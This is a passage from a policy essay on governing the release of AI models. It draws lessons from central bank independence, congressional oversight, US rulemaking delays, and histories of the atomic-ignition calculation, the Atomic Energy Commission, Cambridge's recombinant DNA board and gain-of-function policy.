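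A regulator that worried more about the danger might put the public's gain from the unsafe release at −2 and block the model. If developers knew this, it would rarely have to. But it would also block some models that the public would be better off having, which is the drawback Rogoff identified. In the earlier example about waiting a year, this regulator would use a higher ratio of the harm from catastrophe to the harm from delay than the public does. Voters could sensibly choose such a regulator, but only if someone told them it was more cautious than they are.

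The argument is weaker if a rival has already released an equally dangerous model, because blocking the domestic one then prevents less harm and the right decision may really have changed. An independent agency also binds only its own government, so it can make a promise to domestic companies believable but cannot slow a competitor in another country.

Financial regulation may offer the closest existing parallel to the pressure to release an AI product. Money and Banking's *Making Unelected Power Legitimate* quotes former Bank of England official Paul Tucker, who writes that politicians may want to allow "exuberance in asset markets" because it pleases voters and donors. A regulator that held back a popular AI product would probably be as unwelcome as one that tried to stop a boom.

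### What the central bank data show

*Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance* (Alesina and Summers, 1993) compared sixteen developed countries, using inflation averages for 1955 to 1988. Countries whose politicians controlled the central bank tended to have higher and more variable inflation. The paper found little evidence that political control affected growth, unemployment or real interest rates. Independence therefore seemed to have almost no economic downside, although Rogoff's theory implied that it should have one.

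Many countries have adopted central bank independence since the 1980s. The St. Louis Fed's *Central Bank Independence and Inflation* counts no strongly independent central banks in the 1980s and 28 by 2003, 15 of them in emerging and developing economies.

Until recently, the evidence that central bank independence lowers inflation was weaker for developing countries. *More Effective Than We Thought* (Garriga and Rodriguez, 2019) covers 118 of them from 1980 to 2013. It scores each country's central bank law from 0 to 1 on questions such as who appoints and dismisses the governor, who has the final say on monetary policy, and how much the bank may lend to the government. Moving from low to high independence was associated with inflation about 1 percentage point lower in autocracies and about 6 points lower in full democracies, perhaps because the law makes more difference where governments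 usually obey it. Every part of the score, including the bank's objectives and finances, was associated with lower inflation.

Garriga and Rodriguez later found, in *Central Bank Independence and Inflation Volatility in Developing Countries* (2023), that inflation was steadier under independent central banks in 96 developing countries between 1980 and 2014. The effect was again larger in democracies.

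The main objection to studies linking central bank independence to low inflation is that countries whose people hate inflation may choose independent banks, and would have had low inflation anyway. The Congressional Research Service's *Central Bank Independence and Economic Performance* similarly suggests that these studies may have captured only the immediate reason for low inflation, not the ultimate one. Cargill (1996), in *The Statistical Relationship Between Inflation and Independence of the Central Bank*, argued that the records of the Bank of Japan and the US Federal Reserve contradict the link, and that the statistics behind it are fragile.

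Garriga and Rodriguez tried to address the objection with statistical methods that isolate differences in independence not caused by inflation, and they controlled for world inflation, exchange-rate policy and political unrest. These methods help, but they rest on assumptions that researchers cannot fully test with the data. Some countries may also have chosen independence for reasons that have little to do with hating inflation. In the Mercatus Center's *Paul Tucker on Central Bank Independence and Unelected Power*, Tucker says he thinks Britain's left-wing government made the Bank of England independent to protect itself, because right-wing parties expect the left to mismanage money and hope to benefit when it does.

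A change in the law may achieve little by itself. *When Does Policy Reform Work?* (Acemoglu, Johnson and colleagues, 2008) found that central bank independence reduced inflation mainly in countries that put moderate limits on their politicians. Politicians who face almost no limits ignore the new law, and the law adds little where limits are already strong. The paper also describes a "seesaw effect", in which politicians who lose one tool make more use of another, such as public spending.

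Central bank independence probably lowers inflation in many countries, though by how much is uncertain. For AI, the seesaw effect may be the most useful of these findings. If a regulator could block only the release of a model, a government in a hurry could still let its army use the model, and the company could still use it internally to build the next one.

### Where the comparison with central banks fails

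A central bank can aim for 2% inflation, and most countries publish the actual figure every month, so voters can see within a few years whether the bank is doing its job. An AI regulator would have no such figure, because the catastrophe it exists to prevent may not happen even if the regulator works badly.

If a careless regulator's decisions carry a 1% chance of catastrophe each year and a careful regulator's carry 0.1%, the careless one still has about a 90% chance of going ten years without a catastrophe, against 99% for the careful one. A clean ten-year record is therefore weak evidence of which kind a regulator is. Showing with 95% confidence that the yearly risk is below 1% would take about 300 years without a catastrophe.

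A central bank can also correct its mistakes more easily than a body overseeing AI, because the release of a model's weights is permanent. If the bank sets interest rates too low, it can raise them at its next meeting and inflation can come down again, though some savers may never recover what they lost.

Regulators who try to prevent financial crises are in a position closer to that of an AI regulator. Money and Banking points out that US law sets the Federal Reserve no measurable goal for this job, that much of the information is confidential to individual firms, and that officials have to work with foreign regulators in closed meetings. The blog still finds the case for independence compelling, and would like the law to state the acceptable risk as a number, such as a limit on how often a severe crisis should occur. A similar law for AI would make legislators choose a level of risk in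 public, even though nobody could quickly check whether the regulator had kept to it.

Legislators could also ask for figures on frequent events, such as serious incidents or cases where an outside team finds a dangerous ability that the regulator's own tests missed. These figures would provide feedback every few months, but they would be less reliable than inflation figures because a company can report fewer incidents by looking less hard for them.

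### How legislatures keep control

McCubbins and Schwartz (1984), in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, distinguished two ways for the US Congress to watch agencies. In "police patrol" oversight, members of Congress look for problems themselves by reading documents, commissioning studies, visiting sites and holding hearings. In "fire alarm" oversight, Congress gives citizens and interest groups access to information and the right to sue, and relies on them to complain. McCubbins and Schwartz argued that what many scholars saw as neglect of oversight was a preference for fire alarms, which take little of members' time and draw attention to problems that voters care about.

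Later research gives some support to the view that oversight is common and has effects. *Keeping tabs on the executive* (Selin 2023) finds that Congress oversees agencies much more often, and in more ways, than scholars had thought. Feinstein's *Congress in the Administrative State* concludes that oversight significantly changes what agencies do, although he thinks Congress is poorly designed for the work.

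Fire-alarm oversight, which relies on complaints from outside the agency, works only if outsiders can see the problem. A pensioner knows when an office has refused her claim, but nobody outside an AI company knows when it has started using a new model on its own code. By the time outsiders notice, the decision may be irreversible. Oversight of scaling decisions would therefore need more patrols, or routine inspections, for example by embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with ongoing, employee-like access to a company's systems. Whistleblower protection would also help insiders report problems.

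Legislators also have to judge what experts tell them. *Learning from Oversight* (Lupia and McCubbins, 1994) describes a dispute between scholars who think delegating amounts to giving up power, because experts will use their knowledge to mislead politicians, and scholars who think oversight is enough to prevent this. A legislator who cannot check a safety test can still learn something from two experts with opposite interests, or from a witness who would lose her career if caught lying. But if nearly all the experts work for AI companies or hope to, the legislator can learn much less this way.

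Budgets are another means of control. Congress reviews the budget of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US financial markets, every year and can use the review to influence the commission's policies. The Federal Reserve's budget is outside that process. So was the budget of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which drew its money directly from the Federal Reserve, but politics still affected the bureau. After the 2016 election, the president's budget director also became its acting head, and its policies changed sharply. Independent funding was only part of the bureau's protection from politics, and the courts decide separately how far the law may protect an agency's head from dismissal.

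Some evidence suggests that money and attention from Congress affect how much agencies do. Yackee and Yackee (2012), in *Testing the Ossification Thesis*, studied rules that the US Department of the Interior proposed between 1950 and 1990. After the mid-1970s, two of its four main rule-writing agencies had shrinking budgets and issued fewer rules, while the two with growing budgets issued more. Mentions of an agency by members of Congress in debate followed a broadly similar pattern. However, Congress may have cut the budgets of agencies from which it already wanted fewer rules.

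A sunset clause ends an agency's powers on a set date unless the legislature renews them. This forces a regular debate, which is valuable for a technology that changes quickly. It also weakens the commitment that justified making the agency independent, especially if the date falls near an election. A sunset can also remove protection by accident. In July 2023 Congress let the law behind its counter-terrorism programme for high-risk chemical plants expire, and the government could no longer enforce the programme. An AI law could avoid this by keeping existing safety requirements in force after the date and suspending only the regulator's power to add new ones.

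### Tucker's conditions and an AI safety regulator

Tucker's book *Unelected Power* (2018) gives seven conditions for handing a decision to an agency that neither the government nor the legislature controls from day to day. He wants a wide public debate before any such step. An AI safety regulator with the power to block releases would meet some of his conditions much better than others:

- The goal can be specified. A duty to "keep AI safe" would fail. Tucker (2020), in *Central Banking and the Rule of Law*, writes that committing to something vague "is hardly commitment at all", and contrasts a rule that banks must hold a stated percentage of capital with a standard that they must behave prudently. Legislators could write a clear goal for AI if they settled for something checkable, such as which tests outsiders must finish before a release.
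- Society's preferences are reasonably stable, and the matter involves a major social cost. The possible cost is certainly major. Few people want more engineered diseases, but they may disagree about how many delayed medicines are worth accepting to prevent one, and voters have had only a few years to think about AI.
- The government has trouble committing itself to a settled policy. This is the easiest condition to meet, given the pressure from elections and rivals.
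- The tools are likely to work, and there are experts outside the agency who can judge it. The evaluation gap makes the tools doubtful. There are outside experts, though many depend on AI companies for access, money or future jobs.
- The agency will not make big choices about values, about who gains and loses, or about who holds power. This is the hardest condition for a regulator with a broad mandate. Blocking one company's model could decide which company leads the industry, and a long delay could change the military balance between countries.
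- The legislature can oversee both the agency's work and the system as a whole. Few legislators could judge a safety test. Tucker's standard is less demanding than that, since he doubts that legislators could explain the equilibrium real interest rate but expects them to be able to explain why low inflation is good. For AI, they would need to explain which dangers the regulator must prevent and how much risk it may accept.
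- Society can give officials enough esteem to keep them loyal to the goal. Tucker relies on officials caring more about their reputation for carrying out the mandate than about popularity or their next job. An AI regulator's successes would mostly be invisible, while everybody would notice a product that it had delayed, and AI companies could offer its staff very high salaries.

These conditions count against a fully independent regulator with a broad duty to decide which models are safe enough. In *Reining in Technocracy to Increase Democratic Legitimacy*, an essay for The Regulatory Review, Tucker says that expert bodies can publish advice and leave decisions to politicians, and that insulating an agency from politics makes sense only for goals with wide public support. His reasoning suggests a narrower arrangement, in which an insulated agency could certify whether a model has passed tests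 against a risk limit that the legislature chose, while elected politicians decided how much risk to accept and who should bear it.

Tucker wrote his conditions for powers that elected politicians would otherwise hold. Company officers now make most scaling decisions. They would fall well short of several of the conditions, because no legislature set their goal and they profit from releases. An agency that doesn't meet Tucker's standard could still be more accountable than the present arrangement. The agency has to meet a higher standard if the alternative is a minister who answers to parliament.

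Tucker's advice on design applies to either case. He wants a committee whose members have one vote each and serve long, staggered terms, with no single politician appointing them all. If politicians can overrule the agency, that power should be written into law and used openly. Tucker also insists that officials plan for emergencies, and that only elected politicians extend an agency's powers in a crisis. His rule against "ruinous fines" suits AI less well. A company that expects billions from a release might ignore any smaller penalty, so the regulator would need the power to stop the release.

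### How much time procedure costs

A US agency that wants to make a binding rule usually has to publish a proposal, invite public comment, and explain its final decision. From the 1970s, courts demanded fuller explanations, and presidents had their own staff review important rules. Many legal scholars came to believe that these requirements had "ossified" rulemaking, making it so slow and expensive that agencies gave up on useful rules.

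Yackee and Yackee tested this belief with the 2,792 proposals in their Interior Department data. They compared the years before 1976, when agencies faced fewer of these demands, with the years from 1976 onwards:

| Measure | Before 1976 | 1976 onwards |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals that became final rules | 89% | 88% |
| Final within 200 days of the proposal | about 80% | about 40% |
| Final within a year | about 90% | about 65% |

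The department also issued over 50% more rules per year in the later period, so the extra procedure did not stop it from making rules. Rules did take noticeably longer, though fewer than 1% took five years or more. In return, the public got much better explanations. The average final rule from the National Park Service grew from 849 words to 4,014. In a typical 1959 rule, officials stated only that they had considered all relevant matters, while a 1986 rule about structures and signs in a park near the White House contained nearly 6,000 words summarising and answering comments.

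The comparison cannot show that procedure caused the delay, because other things also changed in the 1970s. Endangered species rules are probably the most relevant example for AI, because rules about AI would also need complex scientific evidence and could be very controversial. From 1974 to 1990 the Fish and Wildlife Service finished nearly all its other rules within a year, but fewer than 60% of its endangered species rules.

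Yackee and Yackee also measure from when an agency publishes its proposal, which leaves out the sometimes lengthy work before it. An earlier study of 150 Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) rules, which counted from when a rule entered the agency's internal system, found an average of three years. According to Legal Planet's *The Slow Pace of Rulemaking* (2016), rules that begin with an additional early notice to the public take over four years on average. Agencies may use such notices mainly for difficult rules, so the notices themselves may not cause the delay. Jotwell, a site where legal scholars review each other's work, reports that the EPA study found hardly any link between White House review and how long a rule took.

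The law professor Richard Pierce replied to Yackee and Yackee in *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real*, published by the GW Regulatory Studies Center. He argues that the time agencies take to make rules should be compared with the deadlines Congress sets, which they rarely meet. His point is strong for AI, where a rule that takes two years may be quick by federal standards and still come after several new generations of models.

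Some of the delay is deliberate. McCubbins and colleagues, in a passage that Yackee and Yackee cite, argue that procedure makes agencies "move slowly and publicly", so that politicians have time to step in before anything changes. An AI law could keep this benefit without a two-year wait for each model if the regulator used the slow procedure once, to decide what tests a model must pass, and then applied those tests to each model within weeks. Central banks similarly set interest rates several times a year under a law that rarely changes.

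Supporters of negotiated rulemaking hoped it would save time. An agency brings companies, citizens' groups and its own staff together to agree on a draft before it publishes a proposal, in the hope that nobody will then sue. *Assessing Consensus* (Coglianese, 1997) examined all 35 negotiated rules that US agencies had finished by the end of 1996, out of more than 47,000 final rules since 1983. The negotiated rules took 835 days on average, ranging from 179 days for one about drawbridges over the Chicago River to almost seven years for one about protecting farmworkers from pesticides.

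An earlier comparison had suggested that negotiation saved the EPA eleven months, but it covered only four negotiated rules. Coglianese looked at all twelve that the agency had completed:

| EPA rules | Average time |
|---|---|
| The four negotiated rules in the earlier study | 778 days |
| All twelve completed negotiated rules | 1,013 days |
| Negotiated rules, including three still unfinished | at least 1,129 days |
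| Ordinary substantial rules | 1,108 days |

If anything, his method favoured negotiation, because he counted from a later point than the earlier study did. Negotiation also took more of the participants' time.

Coglianese found that opponents challenged six of the twelve negotiated EPA rules in court, a higher rate than for EPA rules in general. Twelve rules are too few to prove that negotiation causes lawsuits, but they don't support the claim that it prevents them.

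Some of the challenges came from people who had not taken part in the negotiations. Environmental groups and the owners of an Arizona power station agreed on a plan to reduce air pollution over the Grand Canyon. Irrigation districts that bought electricity from the station then sued, because they expected to pay more for it. They lost, but the case took a year and a half. In another negotiation, oil companies, carmakers and environmentalists agreed on rules for cleaner petrol. Oil companies sued over the details, and so did fuel haulage companies, which had not been represented in the talks. Venezuela and Brazil, whose refineries had to meet different requirements, won a case at the World Trade Organization, and the EPA had to revise the rule.

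## Histories of earlier decisions about catastrophic technologies

An agency can usually correct a mistaken rule about petrol. Scientists and officials have sometimes had to judge technologies where a mistake might have been impossible to correct, which is closer to the position of someone deciding whether to release an AI model. Four American cases show how differently such decisions have been made, by wartime physicists, a federal commission with its own committee in Congress, a panel of city residents, and a long succession of federal advisers and officials.

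### The calculation that the atmosphere would not burn

In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller raised the possibility that an atomic bomb might set fire to the air. The bomb's heat might fuse nitrogen nuclei, and the energy released might spread the reaction around the planet. Arthur Compton, who ran the bomb project's laboratory in Chicago, called this "the ultimate catastrophe". Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* reproduces a passage in which he says that even "the slavery of the Nazis" would be better than taking the chance.

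A few members of the project compared the energy that fusion adds to a patch of very hot air with the energy that the patch loses, mostly as radiation from its electrons. If the losses are larger at every temperature, the reaction dies out. Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin assumed that nitrogen fuses much more easily than anyone expected, and the losses still came out larger. The ratio of losses to gains was lowest, about 1.6, at a temperature that no bomb then planned could reach.

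"Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs" was written up in August 1946, thirteen months after the first nuclear test. An unpublished report from 1943 probably used similar reasoning. Even in 1946, the paper called further work "highly desirable" because the argument was complicated and had little experimental support.

Only people inside the Manhattan Project could object, since almost nobody else knew about the bomb. Daniel Ellsberg, a former US nuclear war planner, found no evidence that the physicists told the country's civilian leaders that the bomb might ignite the atmosphere. The question stayed open, on and off, for about three years, until the test in New Mexico in July 1945. Some of the physicists were still joking about it minutes before the test. James Conant, one of the project's leaders, saw a much longer flash than he expected and thought for a moment that the atmosphere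 had caught fire.

Accounts disagree on Rudner's question of how sure the scientists had needed to be. In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck reported that Compton would have stopped the project if the chance of disaster had exceeded about three in a million. With some 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, that risk equals about 7,000 expected deaths. Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical physicists at Los Alamos, denied that there had ever been any chance of disaster. If Buck's account is right, a scientist set a risk tolerance for the whole world without telling the public. Even if Bethe was right that there was no risk, outsiders had no way of knowing that.

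Later physicists agreed with the conclusion. In 1979 two scientists at the Livermore weapons laboratory calculated that no bomb could make the air or the oceans burn in this way. Igniting the oceans would require about twenty times as much deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, as they contain, and a bomb of 20 million megatons. However, Teller admitted in October 1945 that the first test had been riskier than later, larger bombs would be, because the physicists had been extrapolating further from what they knew.

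The wartime answer was right, but Los Alamos was badly wrong about a hydrogen bomb test at Bikini Atoll in 1954. Its designers expected a yield of about six megatons and got fifteen, because they had assumed that one form of lithium would hardly react.

The secrecy also put public trust at risk. In 1946, the year he won the Nobel Prize in Physics, Percy Bridgman worried that a planned underwater test might ignite the sea, though he admitted that he knew little nuclear physics. He mainly feared that people would later learn how flimsy the evidence for safety had been and turn against science altogether.

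### The Atomic Energy Commission and its committee in Congress

In 1946 Congress gave control of nuclear energy to the Atomic Energy Commission, which had five civilian members. It also created a Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, with nine members from each chamber, to oversee the commission.

Few agencies have had an overseer as powerful as the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC). The committee handled every bill on nuclear matters, and the law required the AEC to keep it "fully and currently informed". From 1951 the AEC had to submit certain decisions to the committee and wait thirty days before acting, which gave the committee time to block them. *9/11 Commission Recommendations*, a 2004 Congressional Research Service study of the committee, reports that Senator Stuart Symington had served on the Senate's Armed Services Committee for eighteen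 years without learning how many atomic weapons the military had or where it kept them. He found out only after he joined the Joint Committee.

The Joint Committee's oversight of the AEC met all of Bovens's conditions for accountability. The committee had the information, it could question the commissioners, and its senators could extract promises from new ones at confirmation hearings. But its members, like the commissioners, wanted more nuclear energy, and they spent much of the 1950s urging a cautious AEC to expand its programmes faster. The scholars Harold Green and Alan Rosenthal concluded in 1961 that the committee was largely exempt from control by Congress. Other members of Congress did not have the secret information, and they usually voted as the committee recommended.

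People who lived near a planned reactor could object at a licensing hearing, and some went to court. But the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) ran the hearings and also managed most of the research on reactor safety. A 1954 law required it both to encourage commercial nuclear power and to regulate its safety. According to the *History* published by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which later took over regulation, the AEC tried to protect the public without imposing requirements that would hold back the industry.

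The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) budgeted far more for developing nuclear power than for regulating it, according to the report that accompanied the Senate Committee on Government Operations' *Energy Reorganization Act of 1974* (1974). In 1969 it had $9 million for regulating the industry, less than 4% of its combined budget for regulation and development. The share planned for 1975 was 13%. The regulators had one laboratory, worth $1.7 million, while the AEC's technical facilities were worth $9.7 billion in total. An internal AEC study found the protection of bomb-grade material in private hands "entirely inadequate" to prevent theft.

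The Atomic Energy Commission handled both nuclear development and licensing for twenty years. President Nixon proposed separating the two in June 1973, and Congress passed the law that President Ford signed in October 1974. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over licensing, and the Energy Research and Development Administration took over development. *Atomic Fission* (Wellock and Boyle, 2025) dates the start of both agencies to January 1975.

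Critics had complained about the conflict of interest for years, but the energy crisis probably explains why reform suddenly moved so fast. Nixon wanted a single agency for energy research, and in November 1973 he asked Congress to consider that proposal separately so that it would pass sooner. The same bill included the reform of nuclear safety.

Nixon's officials wanted to rename the regulators but otherwise leave them unchanged. The Senate committee wanted the regulators to have their own safety researchers, so they would not have to rely on an agency whose job was to develop reactors. Outside evaluators of AI models have a similar problem when they can study a model only on the developer's terms. The committee also wanted prompt reports to Congress and the public about abnormal events, and better access to safety studies for citizens' groups that opposed a licence.

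Congress abolished the Joint Committee in August 1977. The campaign group Common Cause had called it a "huckster for the nuclear power industry". After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, a presidential commission found that some of the old promotional outlook still influenced the new regulator. In 2004 the commission that investigated the 11 September attacks suggested the Joint Committee as a model for overseeing the intelligence agencies, but neither chamber adopted the idea.

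The Atomic Energy Commission's 1974 projections implied that the United States would have about 1,000 nuclear power reactors by 2000, but it had just over 100.

### Recombinant DNA and the Cambridge review board

Recombinant DNA is DNA that scientists have joined from different sources, often from different species. In the early 1970s biologists learned to put it into bacteria, and some of them worried that an engineered germ might escape. In 1974 many biologists voluntarily agreed to postpone certain experiments. In February 1975 they met at the Asilomar conference centre in California, along with some lawyers and journalists.

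The meeting addressed how to do the research safely, not whether to do it. The *Provisional Statement of the Conference Proceedings* describes the meeting's purpose as discussing "appropriate ways to deal with the potential biohazards of this work". An advisory committee of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's main funder of medical research, turned the results into guidelines. Most of the committee's members were biomedical researchers.

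The NIH guidelines on recombinant DNA research came out on 23 June 1976, sixteen months after the Asilomar conference. They ranked laboratories from P1 (lightest precautions) to P4 (heaviest). They also required scientists to use weakened strains for riskier work, so that an escaped organism would struggle to survive. But they applied only to NIH-funded researchers, so private companies did not have to follow them.

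Up to this point scientists had regulated themselves. Science for the People, a left-wing group, had told the Asilomar participants that the public must have a part in the decision, but the first real opportunity came from Harvard's plan to renovate a building in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for a P3 laboratory. According to *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler, 2025), the university advertised a public meeting about the renovation in a newspaper's classified section, without mentioning recombinant DNA, and few people came.

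In June 1976 a local weekly put "Biohazards at Harvard" on its cover, and the mayor of Cambridge, Alfred Vellucci, called hearings. Vellucci enjoyed fights with the university and had once proposed turning Harvard Yard into a car park, but he also represented people who had long lived beside factories without any say in where those were built. On 7 July the city council voted 5–4 for a three-month moratorium, which it later extended by another three months. Science for the People's *Current Opinion* describes the moratorium as covering only P3 and P4 experiments, while Scheffler describes it as covering all recombinant DNA work.

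The council also asked the city manager, James Sullivan, to set up a review board. In a letter for the City of Cambridge (1976), Sullivan explained why he had turned down two obvious ways to choose its members. Supporters and opponents of the research would have spent their time trying to win over the neutral members. A panel of scientists would have been no better, because scientists were the people who disagreed, and he doubted that he could find knowledgeable ones without fixed opinions. He chose nine residents instead, whom Cramer, in *Sullivan Names Nine Residents To Sit On DNA Review Panel*, listed with their occupations:

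- Francis Comunale, the city's health commissioner, as chairman
- Daniel Hayes, a businessman and former mayor, as vice-chairman
- Cornelia Wheeler, a former city councillor
- John Brusch, a doctor who specialised in infectious diseases
- Constance Hughes, a public health nurse and social worker
- Sister Mary Lucille Banach, secretary to a hospital's board of directors
- William LeMessurier, a structural engineer
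- Sheldon Krimsky, who worked on urban and environmental policy at Tufts University
- Mary Nicoloro, a member of a neighbourhood committee

None of the board's members did research in biology, so they were lay people on recombinant DNA. But four had jobs connected with health, two had held elected office, and Krimsky was sympathetic to Science for the People, so they were not a cross-section of the city. Since Sullivan picked them himself, the board was not a citizens' assembly in the modern sense. The local newspaper Cambridge Day counts only seven working members, so a couple of those he named may have dropped out.

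Sullivan gave the board two months, but it took more than four. It met twice a week and ran its sessions like a jury trial. The Harvard Crimson's *Testing 'God's Law'* reports 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people, followed by 25 hours of deliberation. Members could hire consultants, see the laboratory designs and ask the universities' safety committees for reports. They cross-examined scientists on both sides. Scheffler adds that they wanted proof of safety "beyond all reasonable doubt", which is a much harder test than the scientists at Asilomar had set themselves.

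In December 1976 the members unanimously recommended that P3 research go ahead in Cambridge under the NIH guidelines and some extra safeguards. They left aside the "philosophical issues" of genetic engineering as outside their instructions, but insisted that "the inner circles of the scientific establishment" should not settle the balance of risks and benefits alone. They also thought being outsiders had helped them, because they never worried about universities losing grants or staff.

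On 7 February 1977 the council adopted nearly all their recommendations by nine votes to none. Vellucci had proposed a complete ban, which failed, as Dalton, in *City Council Approves DNA Research*, reported, and he then voted with the others. The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) made the NIH guidelines part of the city's own law and added to them:

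- Laboratories had to write a safety manual and train all their staff.
- They had to test whether engineered organisms resisted common antibiotics, and try to detect whether any had survived inside laboratory workers.
- They had to investigate unusual illnesses among staff and report them to the city's health commissioner.
- Each institution's safety committee needed at least one member from the community, whom a city board had approved.
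- Work at P3 had to use specially weakened organisms that the NIH had certified, and the city banned anything riskier.

A new city committee would review proposals and visit laboratories. Offenders faced a fine of $200 a day, and the health commissioner could close their laboratories.

The board mostly accepted the scientists' view of which experiments were safe enough, and most of the rules it added were for detecting accidents and reporting them to the city. A panel of biologists could have thought of these rules too, but the biologists who drafted the NIH guidelines had not included a way for neighbours to find out that something had gone wrong.

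The Harvard Crimson reported that the biologist George Wald and the biochemist Matthew Meselson, who disagreed about the research, both praised the result. The scientists who had to obey the ordinance were less pleased. David Baltimore, a Nobel laureate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), complained to its provost that the city had forbidden work the NIH allowed, and wrote, "We need to be cloning now." Some Harvard biologists had to borrow space in other laboratories until their own was ready. The city's next health commissioner replied to such complaints that if safe enough organisms did not exist, that was a reason to create them.

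As fear of engineered germs faded, Cambridge's recombinant DNA rules lapsed for a time. By 1979 the city committee had lost so many members that it could no longer enforce them. A 1978 ordinance had also repealed them by accident, which came to light only in 1980, when the biotechnology company Biogen asked about opening a laboratory. Biogen worked with the city to restore the rules because it wanted to build near MIT and Harvard and preferred strict rules it could plan around to a new fight in a town that had none. The council passed a revised version in 1981. The City of Cambridge's *Recombinant DNA Ordinance* (2022) still provides for the committee, under a slightly different name.

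About ninety communities in the Boston area had passed similar rules by 2024, and the area now has the densest cluster of biotechnology research in the world. The rules did not stop the industry from growing, and Scheffler argues that they helped it. It is harder to say whether they made anyone safer. George Church, a Harvard geneticist who did this research from the beginning, supports strong regulation but thinks the debate overlooked deliberate misuse. Almost all of the debate was about accidents. The board's instructions were also about accidents, so an intelligent and conscientious panel missed what many people now see as the more serious danger.

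### Research that makes pathogens more dangerous

Scientists sometimes give a virus new abilities, such as spreading more easily, to learn what natural viruses might do. In 2011 two teams, under Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States and Japan, modified H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. They wanted to publish their results in the journals *Science* and *Nature*.

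The US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a group of outside experts, for advice. In December 2011 the board recommended that the journals leave out the details that would let others repeat the work. In March 2012, after seeing revised manuscripts and hearing more evidence, it voted unanimously to recommend publishing Kawaoka's paper in full and 12–6 to recommend publishing Fouchier's. Both papers appeared within three months. The board had no power to forbid publication. Scientists argued loudly on both sides, but the public had no formal part in the decision. The board could easily reverse its advice to withhold details, but no one can undo publication, just as no one can take back a model's released weights.

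In October 2014, after accidents with anthrax and flu at federal laboratories, the White House paused new funding for experiments that might make flu, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. The NIH lifted the pause in December 2017, and the health department began to review such proposals under a new framework before funding them. The department looked at only a handful of projects and did not publish the names of its reviewers. Critics said the public had no way to judge its decisions.

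The Biden administration issued a broader policy on gain-of-function research in May 2024, to take effect a year later. President Trump ordered a replacement on 5 May 2025, the day before the Biden policy was due to start. His order gave officials 120 days to produce the replacement, but they took almost fifteen months. *NIH Announces Policy to Prohibit Gain-of-Function Research* (Salgado, 2026), a partisan article that welcomes the change, dates the announcement to 28 July 2026 and quotes the NIH's director, Jay Bhattacharya, calling the new policy the government's first explicit prohibition.

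*美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), from the Chinese news site 虎嗅网, describes the new US policy on high-risk pathogen research. The government will no longer fund seven kinds of experiment, including work that helps a pathogen spread or evade the immune system, the revival of extinct pathogens, and research on "mirror life", engineered microbes built from mirror images of life's normal molecules. The policy seems to apply to every pathogen, and no longer only to those that could cause a pandemic. An independent board, rather than the agencies that fund the research, will review it. Researchers who break the rules can lose their funding and be barred from new federal life-science grants for up to five years.

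Even people who had wanted stricter rules were unhappy with the policy. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, a long-standing critic of risky pathogen research, thinks its vague wording could make it either too loose or too strict, depending on how officials read it. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) mentions the same worry. Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist at Johns Hopkins University, thinks the policy will discourage all research on infectious disease. Experts interviewed in Martonicz's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026) feared that the country would be less ready for the next outbreak.

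The government had already paused 40 projects in 2025, and they remain paused. According to 虎嗅网, about half of them concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. With the NIH's old P1 to P4 levels, a biologist at least knew in advance which rules applied to an experiment. Under the new policy, researchers must weigh the risks and benefits themselves before they apply, and they may not know whether the government will agree.

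Since 2011, the US government has advised censoring research on dangerous pathogens, dropped that advice, paused funding, resumed it with reviews, planned wider reviews, and banned funding for whole categories of the research. Presidents and officials made nearly all these changes without a new law. Voters can therefore easily change the policy by electing someone else, but a scientist starting a five-year study cannot rely on it staying the same. The rules depend mainly on federal funding, so a privately funded laboratory can ignore them unless Congress acts, as the administration now wants it to.

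### The four cases compared

| | Atmosphere | Nuclear power | Recombinant DNA | Dangerous pathogens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who decided | A few physicists and project leaders | The AEC, with the Joint Committee | Scientists and the NIH, then a lay board and the Cambridge council | Advisory board, journals, health officials and presidents |
| Who could object | Colleagues inside the project | The Joint Committee, and people who opposed a licence | In Cambridge, any resident or scientist, in public | Mainly scientists |
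| How long it took | About three years | Twenty years from the double role to the split | Sixteen months from Asilomar to the guidelines, then seven months in Cambridge | Fourteen years so far |
| What they decided | To go ahead with the test | To promote and regulate together, then to separate the two | To allow the research with safeguards | To publish in 2012, and since then to pause, resume and ban funding |
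| Later judgement | Right answer, which outsiders could not check | Powerful oversight with the wrong loyalties | Praise from both sides, but deliberate misuse overlooked | Still disputed |

Cambridge was the fastest of the four, taking exactly seven months from the council's moratorium to a binding law, although it is the only case in which amateurs had to learn the science first. The question was narrow, and the board could start from detailed guidelines the NIH had already written. The universities also had a strong reason to cooperate, because the riskier research could not begin until the city decided. An AI company that may release a model unless someone stops it has much less reason to help a review finish quickly.

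The cases also suggest that it matters whom a body is insulated from. The Joint Committee was insulated from almost everyone except the people it was supposed to oversee. The Cambridge board's members did not work in the field and had no grants to lose, which may have mattered more than formal protections such as fixed terms. Today's biosecurity advisers have expertise, but presidents can replace the policies they work under at any time.

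Only the recombinant DNA case offers much direct evidence about public trust, and some of the best comes from Somerville, next to Cambridge. In 1981 a biotechnology company, the Genetics Institute, wanted to open a laboratory in Somerville, which had no rules for recombinant DNA work and had never held a review. The company's founder, the biochemist Mark Ptashne, said he would swallow anything the laboratory made, but he did not persuade the roughly 200 residents who came to discuss the plan. The city refused the company a permit, and the company gave up on the site. Somerville's residents had the company's word that the work was safe, while people in Cambridge had seen their neighbours question the scientists for months. The comparison is only suggestive, because the towns differed in other ways too.

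### What four chosen cases cannot show

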